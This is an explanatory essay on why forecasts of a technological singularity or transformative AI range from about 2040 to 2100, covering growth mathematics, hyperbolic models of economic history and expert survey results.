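# Forecasting economic and social change around a technological singularity, and why expected dates range from 2040 to 2100

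## Growth rates, singularities and forecast dates: the basic terms

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast that past trends no longer help predict what follows. Most people who expect a singularity think artificial intelligence will cause it by taking over the work that people now do, including research. Well-informed people looking at the same AI systems can disagree about the date, with some expecting a transformed economy by 2040 and others expecting no such change before 2100.

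Some of that gap is disagreement about machines or economies, and some is only apparent, because the two people are giving dates for different events or quoting different parts of similar forecasts. Telling the two apart takes a little arithmetic and a few definitions.

### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output rises in a year. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at that rate. For a yearly rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

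| Growth a year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The top two rows show actual growth rates. According to Davidson's (2021) *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, world output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and output per person in the richest economies by about 2%. The 30% row, roughly ten times today's pace, is the usual threshold for what forecasters call explosive growth. Output grows about nineteenfold in a century at 3% a year, but in a little over eleven years at 30%.

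Growth at any constant rate, whether 3% or 30%, is exponential. In hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises as output rises, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. The essay *1960*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a world of 100 million people in AD 1 whose population takes 1,000 years to double, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. The population reaches about 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. The doubling times never add up to more than 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before about the year 2000.

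Smith and Moore, in a teaching text for the Mathematical Association of America, write the general case as dP/dt = kP^(1+r), where P is the growing quantity and k is a constant. The growth rate is kP^r. If r is zero, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is above zero, integrating gives P = 1/[rk(T − t)]^(1/r). As t approaches the date T, the bracket shrinks to zero and P goes to infinity.

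The equation implies that T is 1/(r × g) years away, where g is today's growth rate. If g is 3%, the wait is 33 years when r is 1 and 67 years when r is 0.5. Two people who agree on today's growth rate and the general shape of the curve can therefore reach dates more than thirty years apart if they disagree only about how strongly size feeds back into growth.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains the feedback with an example economy in which one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the workers, machines and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, which doubles output. Doubling technology as well makes both copies twice as productive, because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. This raises output to 4. The next generation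 has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. Another generation brings it to 1,764. Output therefore grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49. If technology stood still, or improved at a fixed rate whatever people spent on research, this feedback would not occur.

### Why infinity is not a forecast

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value, as P does at T. Taken literally, this would mean an economy producing an infinite amount on a particular date. Roodman's hyperbolic curve, fitted to the historical record, reaches infinity around 2047, but he does not predict infinite output in that or any other year. He interprets an infinity as the limit of the range in which a model is accurate, beyond which something the model left out has become too large to ignore.

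Roodman names some features of real economies that the equations may omit. Real innovations take time to adopt, but the equations treat innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that reach the whole world instantly. The four-input economy above moves one generation at a time instead, so it produces enormous numbers but never reaches infinity. The equations also omit natural resources. When Roodman adds a stock of resources that production depletes, his simulated economy shoots up and then collapses.

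A model that breaks down at 2047 may still be right that growth would speed up a great deal before then. But the blow-up date is only the point where the equation fails, so quoting it as the expected date of a real event is a misreading.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The oldest of the three ideas is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers notes that people now often call this explosion "the singularity". Good's argument concerns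 the abilities of machines and includes no claim about how fast output grows. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word and gave it a different emphasis. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause is greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Vinge defined the event by the limit it places on prediction. He offered only analogies for what would happen a month or two afterwards, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. A forecaster who fully accepts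 Vinge's definition can date the singularity but has little basis for describing wages or taxes after it.

Economists usually define a singularity by something they could measure. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) uses the word for a boundary after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. This acceleration would show up in national accounts, and the tests Nordhaus proposed suggested that it was not near. He also explained why better computers need not cause it. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, yet productivity growth had not accelerated in recent years. People need food and other goods as well as information, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. Growth would accelerate sharply only if information could readily replace these other things,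 either in what people buy or in how firms produce.

These events need not happen together. Machines in a few data centres might redesign themselves to superhuman level while construction delays or regulation keep growth near 3% for years. Growth might also accelerate without superhuman intelligence, if machines became good, cheap substitutes for ordinary workers. A forecast that "the singularity will come in 2045" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which event is meant.

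### The events that forecasters date

Careful forecasters tend to avoid the word and date something narrower. Four events come up repeatedly.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. A single system in a laboratory could meet this definition. Full automation of labour is the state in which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Unlike AGI, it depends on cost and requires robots capable of physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Both terms describe what machines could do, so full automation of labour could be reached before firms have installed the machines.

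*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. Davidson judges it plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

Transformative AI has the least settled meaning of the four terms. Broadly, it means AI of any design whose effect on the economy or society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, but writers narrow this in different ways. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose draft report Davidson cites, used the term for AI that drives world output to grow by 20–30% a year. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* uses it for AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future" and gives no figure. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, introducing the conference volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describe the technology by its abilities.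 They borrow a description from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

The choice between these definitions can change a forecast even when the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Suppose an economist is sure that machines will outdo people at all mental work by 2032, and that slow sectors will keep growth below 10% for the rest of the century. She would date transformative AI to 2032 under the definition by abilities, but would say "not this century" under Cotra's definition.

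Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and a leading economist, is a real precedent for her. In 1965 he wrote that computers would be able to do anything a person can do "in our time". He also expected automation to bring a continuing rise in productivity that would not be greatly accelerated. Nordhaus, who recounts this, thinks the second belief is hard to reconcile with the first, since machines that duplicate people would probably make productivity grow much faster. That is a substantive objection about how economies work, but it does not show that Simon contradicted himself, because a forecast about computers leads to a forecast about growth only with an economic argument connecting them.

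A consistent forecaster might therefore say 2035 for AGI, 2045 for transformative AI in the broad sense, 2065 for full automation of labour and 2080 for explosive growth, if it comes at all. (These dates are invented for illustration.) Full automation can hardly come before AGI, because it includes the cognitive occupations. Explosive growth could come before full automation, however, if machines did enough of the work that the remainder did not hold back the rest of the economy. Wording also has large effects in practice. Karnofsky mentions that when a survey of AI researchers put its question slightly differently to a minority of them, those researchers gave much later dates.

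### How to read a median date

A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over dates, including some probability that the event never happens. People usually quote the median date, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. The median is a reasonable single-number summary, but it omits most of the information in the distribution.

In about 2021, Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His median, 2060, does not show the chance he gave to arrival by 2036, or the roughly one in three chance that it would not arrive this century. Davidson reports Cotra's figures as about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra's median is only ten years earlier than Karnofsky's, but Cotra left about a 20% chance of arrival after 2100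 or never, compared with his 33% or so.

A median can also be conditional on the event happening, which makes it earlier. Suppose Karnofsky had given his median date on the condition that transformative AI arrives this century. He gives that a two-thirds chance, so his conditional median is the date by which his probability reaches one third. A straight line between his figures for 2036 and 2060 puts that at about 2050. The same beliefs can produce a headline date of 2050 or 2060, depending on a condition that newspapers often omit. The difference is larger for more sceptical forecasters. Someone who gives the event a 45% chance of ever happening has no unconditional median, but can still properly report a conditional one.

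A forecaster with a late median can still think an early date is possible. The philosopher Toby Ord has a median of 2038 for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. According to Wiblin's summary of the same interview, Ord said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that a wide range of dates is the correct response to lasting disagreement among experts. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to assume that equally informed people who disagree with them are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, and Ord sees no good reason to assume that. The argument seems right when the experts are dating the same event. It needs some care when one means AGI and another means explosive growth, because part of the gap between their dates comes from dating different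 events. Combining those dates into one wide distribution would not give a forecast of either event.

### The four links in a forecast

A forecast date for a transformed economy depends on how the event is defined, when AI can do most human work, how such AI affects growth, and how long firms and governments take to adopt it. Arguments about "timelines" are often only about the second of these. On the last two, Agrawal and colleagues cite work by the economist Ben Jones, who finds that the need for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would delay the effects of even unlimited machine intelligence.

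Moderate differences at each step produce a large difference in the final forecast. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that growth reaches 30% a year by 2070. The first gives a 90% chance that the necessary AI exists by 2060, an 80% chance that such AI can push growth that high, and a 90% chance that adoption is quick enough for it to happen by 2070. The product is 65%, so her median date falls before 2070. The second gives 80%, 50% and 70%, for a product of 28%. His median may fall after 2100 or not exist, even though the two differ by only ten percentage points on whether the AI exists by 2060.

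## What the surveys asked and the dates they got

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. Taken together, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, so the 69-year gap needs explaining before anyone relies on either date.

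### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research. Each respondent got a random selection of the questions. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", defined as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerned full automation of labour, defined in nearly the same way but for every occupation instead of every task. Both came with instructions to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is part of the job, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

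| Question | People answering | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Respondents were assigned their questions at random, so a difference of opinion between the two groups can hardly explain the 69-year gap, and something about the questions must be responsible.

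Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the two forecasts, but one of the explanations they suggest is that only the every-task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the every-occupation question may have allowed for a war or a collapse. This does not seem enough to explain the whole gap. A straight line between the every-task dates gives about a 30% chance by 2037, while the every-occupation group gave 10%. Fear of a permanent halt to research would explain that difference only if it removed two thirds of the probability, and the every-occupation forecast could then never have reached 50%. A temporary disruption would have to set research back by decades.

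The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest occupation to automate will probably give a later date than someone who is asked about "every task" and thinks of typical tasks.

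In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raised two further possibilities. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given the date when employers would actually have replaced everyone. The list of last occupations is some evidence against the first idea. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77, and then health care, management and the arts. Most of these are desk or laboratory jobs, although some researchers may have just named their own occupation. Nothing in the published answers rules out the second idea. If it is right, the 2116 date already includes a delay for adoption, and adding another would count that delay twice.

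A smaller change of wording also moved the dates. Half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until each. The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for the every-task question) and estimated the probability for each. On the every-task question, the first group put the 50% point in 2040, 17 years away, and the second group put it in 2057, 34 years away. Earlier surveys had shown the same pattern, and nobody knows which version is more accurate. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two versions equally.

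That date also depends on how Grace and colleagues combined the answers. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. That year can be later than the typical respondent's own median, because a minority with very late dates can keep the average low for a long time. If a quarter of respondents gave an event almost no chance this century, the others' average probability would have to reach two thirds before the combined curve reached 50%.

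### How the dates have moved since 2016

AI Impacts has asked these questions four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the 2016 survey, which 21% of the researchers contacted answered. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the next survey as a rerun with almost identical questions. The results of the newest survey appeared in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main figures.

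| Year of answers | Respondents | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 50% | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts collected the answers behind the newest figures in December 2024, so they reflect researchers' views before any of the 2025 and 2026 systems were released. In these figures, even the every-occupation date, for years the standard example of an expert forecast beyond 2100, falls just inside this century.

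Portfolio points out that the expected wait for the every-task event fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight of those 27 years are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to respondents forecasting an earlier date. Most of that change happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, when the every-task date moved 13 years earlier and the every-occupation date 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on four additional venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original venues held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the added venues do not explain the shift.

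Views on specific abilities barely moved over the same period. Both surveys covered the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. On average the expected date moved one year earlier, and for 11 of the 32 it moved later. If researchers based their long-range dates on their views about particular abilities, a one-year average shift in those views would hardly move the long-range dates by 48 years. The long-range dates look more like impressions of how fast the field is moving. Such impressions can still carry information, but a shift of several decades in them is weak evidence that researchers learned anything that would justify so large a change.

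### A median that assumes AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's AGI dates from a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The definition requires a system that is on sale and that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional better than 90% of their peers on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This is easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition in that it leaves out physical work, allows the system to fall short on a tenth of the tasks and does not require it to be cheaper than people. It is harder in that the system must outperform a very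 good professional. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had defined human-level machine intelligence differently, as doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

The panel's forecast of AGI was also indirect. Members gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but chose 2047.

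The 2050 date assumes that the panel reaches agreement this century, but there is a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 accounts for that chance.

| By the end of | Chance, if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives an unconditional median of about 2057. For the same reason, the superforecasters' unconditional median must be later than 2047.

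This conversion is only illustrative, because it combines two medians that may belong to different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, one member gives AGI a 95% chance, with a conditional median of 2035, so her unconditional median is slightly after 2035. Another gives 80% and 2060, so his is later than 2060. The third gives 40% and 2050, and so has no unconditional median. The group medians are 80% and 2050, as in the real panel, but the middle forecaster's unconditional date is later than 2060. With a different mix of members, it could as easily be earlier than 2057. Finding the real panel's median unconditional date would require the individual answers.

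Panel members also rated AI's likely social impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, compared with roughly 20% for agreed AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. Still, some experts seem to expect enormous effects from systems that would not meet the panel's definition of AGI, or that most of their colleagues would be slow to recognise as AGI.

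Across all the panel's early questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half the variation in answers to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert was the best judge would therefore still leave a wide range of dates.

### Forecasting specialists and open platforms

The same institute had earlier brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Experts gave 45.5% and 85%, though at most 15 of them answered. Linear interpolation gives medians of about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. Superforecasters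 therefore expected AGI about twenty years later than experts did in 2022, but their conditional date on the 2026 panel was three years earlier than the experts'. Changed opinions can't explain all of this difference, because the participants and the question had also changed.

In a separate question about economic growth, the tournament asked whether world output would exceed 115% of its previous peak. Measuring from the peak keeps a recovery after a crash from counting as a boom. The required 15% rise is about half the usual threshold for explosive growth. A forecaster could confidently expect Bostrom's announcement and still give such growth almost no chance.

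Samotsvety (2023), a small group of specialist forecasters, published AGI dates in January 2023 that people still quote. The group forecast when a machine would pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges talk with the machine and with people and try hard to tell which is which. The eight members who took part gave an average probability of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The average of their medians was 2041. Six of the medians fell between 2034 and 2039, and the other two, 2050 and 2060, pulled the average up. Two members named no year by which they would be 90% sure. They left a 10–20% chance that AGI never arrives because some other catastrophe might come first, so that figure is weak evidence about whether the technology is possible.

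These forecasts differ much less about 2100 than about 2050.

| Forecast of AGI | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 45.5% | 85% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 63% | 81% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 (converted) | 40% | 80% |

The definitions vary, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, all four groups give only a 15–25% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never, though their figures for 2050 differ by a factor of three. Someone who expects no transformed economy before 2100 may doubt that AGI will arrive by then. Otherwise, they must expect AGI to arrive before 2100 but not to transform the economy by that date.

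The earliest dates come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it. As of July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with nearly 2,000 forecasters on each question. The second question requires a system to pass stricter tests, one of which involves assembling a model car. Grace and colleagues report that the site's AGI median moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

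When AGI is defined loosely enough, some researchers say it already exists. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers, describing AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said such a system exists and another 24.3% expected one within two years. This was a small press poll, so the percentages deserve little weight. But it is hard to imagine a fifth of any group of researchers saying that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

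### How much weight the dates can bear

Researchers have worried about who answers these surveys since the early ones. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a 2012–13 survey in which the typical respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of that survey's 170 respondents came from a list of the most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, a specialty that attracts people who think AGI is achievable.

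AI Impacts avoids that problem by inviting everyone it can reach who has published at the chosen venues, and by saying little about the subject in the invitation. The response rate was low, at 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, but Grace and colleagues looked for differences between those who replied and those who didn't and found no large ones. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This eases the concern about bias, since the sample is evidently not full of enthusiasts, but it also means that most of the dates are quick guesses by people who know the technology and have not worked on the question.

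The dates also vary with respondents' backgrounds. In 2023, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These staff see the newest systems first, but they also have a financial and career stake in rapid progress, so it is unclear whether including more of them would make the dates more accurate.

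Samotsvety's members are experienced forecasters, but they note that their track record comes mostly from questions that resolve within twelve months. They also acknowledge that members who consider AI important may have been more likely to take part. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, examines forecasts from five kinds of expert and judges none of them especially reliable. It concludes that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

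Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2047, but some shorter-range predictions by similar people have reached their dates. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. A single miss proves little, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

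Something similar began to happen on the 2026 panel, however. Members forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The research organisation METR measures these tasks by how long they take a skilled human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so more than four fifths of the expected rise had occurred in under three weeks.

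Other forecasts overestimated progress. Grace and colleagues compared the 18 milestones that appeared in both the 2016 survey and the later ones, and found that researchers now expected 15 of them later than before, which suggests that progress on most of those tasks was slower than the 2016 respondents had expected. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, describes a case in which forecasters expected a higher benchmark score than AI models achieved, and attributes the shortfall to a few hard problems or perhaps chance.

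The recent misses are a reason to move AGI dates somewhat earlier, especially the superforecasters' dates from 2022, but it is hard to say how much earlier. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the scores are relevant to the dates. But it also argues that a late date need not imply slow progress on benchmarks. A forecaster might expect every test score to rise quickly and still say 2070 because she doubts that a machine that passes tests could run a building site or a hospital ward, and the Olympiad result gives her little reason to change that view.

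## Reading a date off the long record of economic growth

Forecasters can also estimate a date without asking anyone about AI, by fitting a curve to estimates of world population or output over thousands of years and extending it. Psychologists call this an outside view, meaning a prediction based on how often something has happened before rather than on the details of the present case. Growth sped up a great deal after people took up farming and again after they industrialised, so the record gives some reason to expect a third acceleration. Researchers' curves put it anywhere from the 2020s to the 2170s, and much of that spread comes from one number in the equation.

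### The doomsday equation

The best-known early attempt used population. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot claimed that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The three had gathered 24 estimates of world population up to 1958 and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. *Time* reported in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and used the equation as an attention-getting illustration.

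Under that proportional rule, the growth rate in any year is one divided by the number of years left. In 1968, with 59 years left, growth on the curve was 1.7%. Actual growth peaked that year at 2.1%, according to Roodman, so population was if anything ahead of the forecast. By 2019, growth on the curve was almost 13% a year, while actual growth had fallen to about 1%. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* says that population dropped below the curve around 2000, and that a doomsday around 2100 fits the data reasonably well if the exponent changes. The same record and the same kind of equation therefore allow dates more than seventy years apart.

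The curve also needed an explanation, because a population whose members had no effect on one another would grow at a constant rate. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained it with two assumptions. The first is that technology limits population. When a better crop raises the food supply, more children survive, until income per person is back at subsistence. The second is that any number of people can use the same idea, so a larger population has more potential inventors and improves technology faster for everyone. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast, which lets the population grow twice as fast.

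Kremer also compared societies that could not exchange technology. Those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for the mechanism than a good fit to the world total, because many curves can fit a single rising line.

### How one exponent moves the date

For output Y, Smith and Moore's equation for hyperbolic growth becomes dY/dt = aY^(1+B), where a is a constant and B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with output. Doubling output doubles the growth rate if B is 1 and raises it by about 41% if B is 0.5. As before, output diverges after 1/(B × g) years, where g is today's growth rate. The table starts from growth of 3% in 2026.

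| B | Output diverges | Growth reaches 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 2053 | 2051 |
| 1 | 2059 | 2056 |
| 0.55 | 2087 | 2081 |
| 0.5 | 2093 | 2086 |
| 0.43 | 2104 | 2096 |

Kremer's proportional rule means that B is 1, and one of his regressions on population gave 1.22, according to Roodman's (2020) *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Roodman's own estimates for world output include 0.55 and 0.43. This range is enough to move explosive growth from the 2050s to the 2090s. The date also depends on the starting growth rate. If B is 0.5, starting at 2.5% instead of 3% moves the divergence from 2093 to 2106.

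The formula also predicts how growth should change before the date. The growth rate is 1/(B × years left), so it doubles each time the remaining wait halves. By 2036 it should be about 4.3% if B is 1 and 3.5% if B is 0.5. A few good or bad years could hide a difference that small, so another decade of data may not be enough to determine B. But if growth stays at 3%, the calculated date gets one year later every year.

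### Adding the accidents of history

Smooth curves leave out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman used mathematics from stock option pricing to build a model in which random shocks continually affect output and carry forward, so that a bad century delays later growth. He fitted it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and got an exponent of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. His 2047 date for infinite output is the model's median, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. Growth of 30% a year is a more meaningful threshold, and Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, says the model gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2043.

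Roodman's fitted model puts the chance that the explosion never happens at about 1 in 10^69, though he had hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible. That figure assumes the equation is correct, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how likely an explosion is in the real world.

The date depends on which data series the model is fitted to. If the record of world output starts a million years ago, the model gives 2060 with yearly figures after 1950, or 2041 with one figure per decade. Using world population instead of output gives 2175. With output per person, the model fails badly, and its typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BC.

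With the preferred estimate's exponent of 0.55, growth of 3% gives 2087 in the table above, forty years after Roodman's median. The formula requires growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019 for output to become infinite 28 years later with that exponent. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Roodman's curve matches the level of output in 2019 but is much too steep there, so the early date depends on growth rising to the curve's rate almost at once.

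In one robustness check, Roodman stopped the data in 2000 and got a median date of 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. He acknowledges that growth has been slower than the model predicts since 1960 and was faster in the nineteenth century. When the model is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its simulations. Karnofsky noted in 2021 that Roodman's report had not had an outside review, although economists had reviewed Davidson's report, which draws on much of Roodman's analysis.

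### Growth in steps

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) instead treats history as a few long periods of steady growth, each with its own doubling time, with growth in each much faster than in the last.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
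| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming doubled output about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. If the next mode of growth speeds up by a similar factor, the doubling time will fall from industry's 6.3 years to between one and two and a half weeks. According to Roodman, a later version of the paper shortens this to days.

To date the next transition, Hanson counted how many times output had doubled under each earlier mode before the next took over. Applying those counts to industry gave 1976 or 1996, both already past. A second way of counting gave 2067 or 2075. When he included the growth of animal brains before humans as another earlier mode, the two methods gave 2072 and 2120. In a separate essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson reasoned from the supply and demand for investment capital and expected fast growth in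 roughly another century and a half.

Hanson's steps fitted his data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for his best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The steps should fit better, however, because they have more adjustable numbers. They also imply that the industrial economy is heading for a doubling time of about six years, or growth of nearly 12% a year, but output took 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson himself found the timing fragile. Using only data up to 1900, the same model placed the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. Since the model's date for a transition already under way was off by forty years, there is little reason to rely on its date for the next one.

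### Whether the early record shows a curve at all

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examined the data behind these fits and found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. Much of the early record is guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. To estimate early output, Roodman also assumes that income was $400 per person in 10,000 BC and, for dates before 1500 that lack an estimate, that it rose in step with population.

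The growth rates below come from population figures in DeLong (1998), whose work also supplied Hanson's output series.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% |
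| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.74% |

In DeLong's estimates, growth was slower in the first thousand years AD than in the thousand years before, when the world had fewer people. But if the true population in AD 1 was two thirds of his figure, growth was about 0.08% a year in both periods. If it was one and a half times his figure, growth after AD 1 was almost zero. An error of that size is quite possible, so we can't tell from the early rows whether growth was speeding up, steady or slowing down.

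Roodman tested his fit by shifting all the early output figures in line with their estimated uncertainty. The median date moved only to 2050 when he lowered them and to 2043 when he raised them, so a consistent bias in the early data matters little for the date. The test does not cover errors that vary from century to century, which could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

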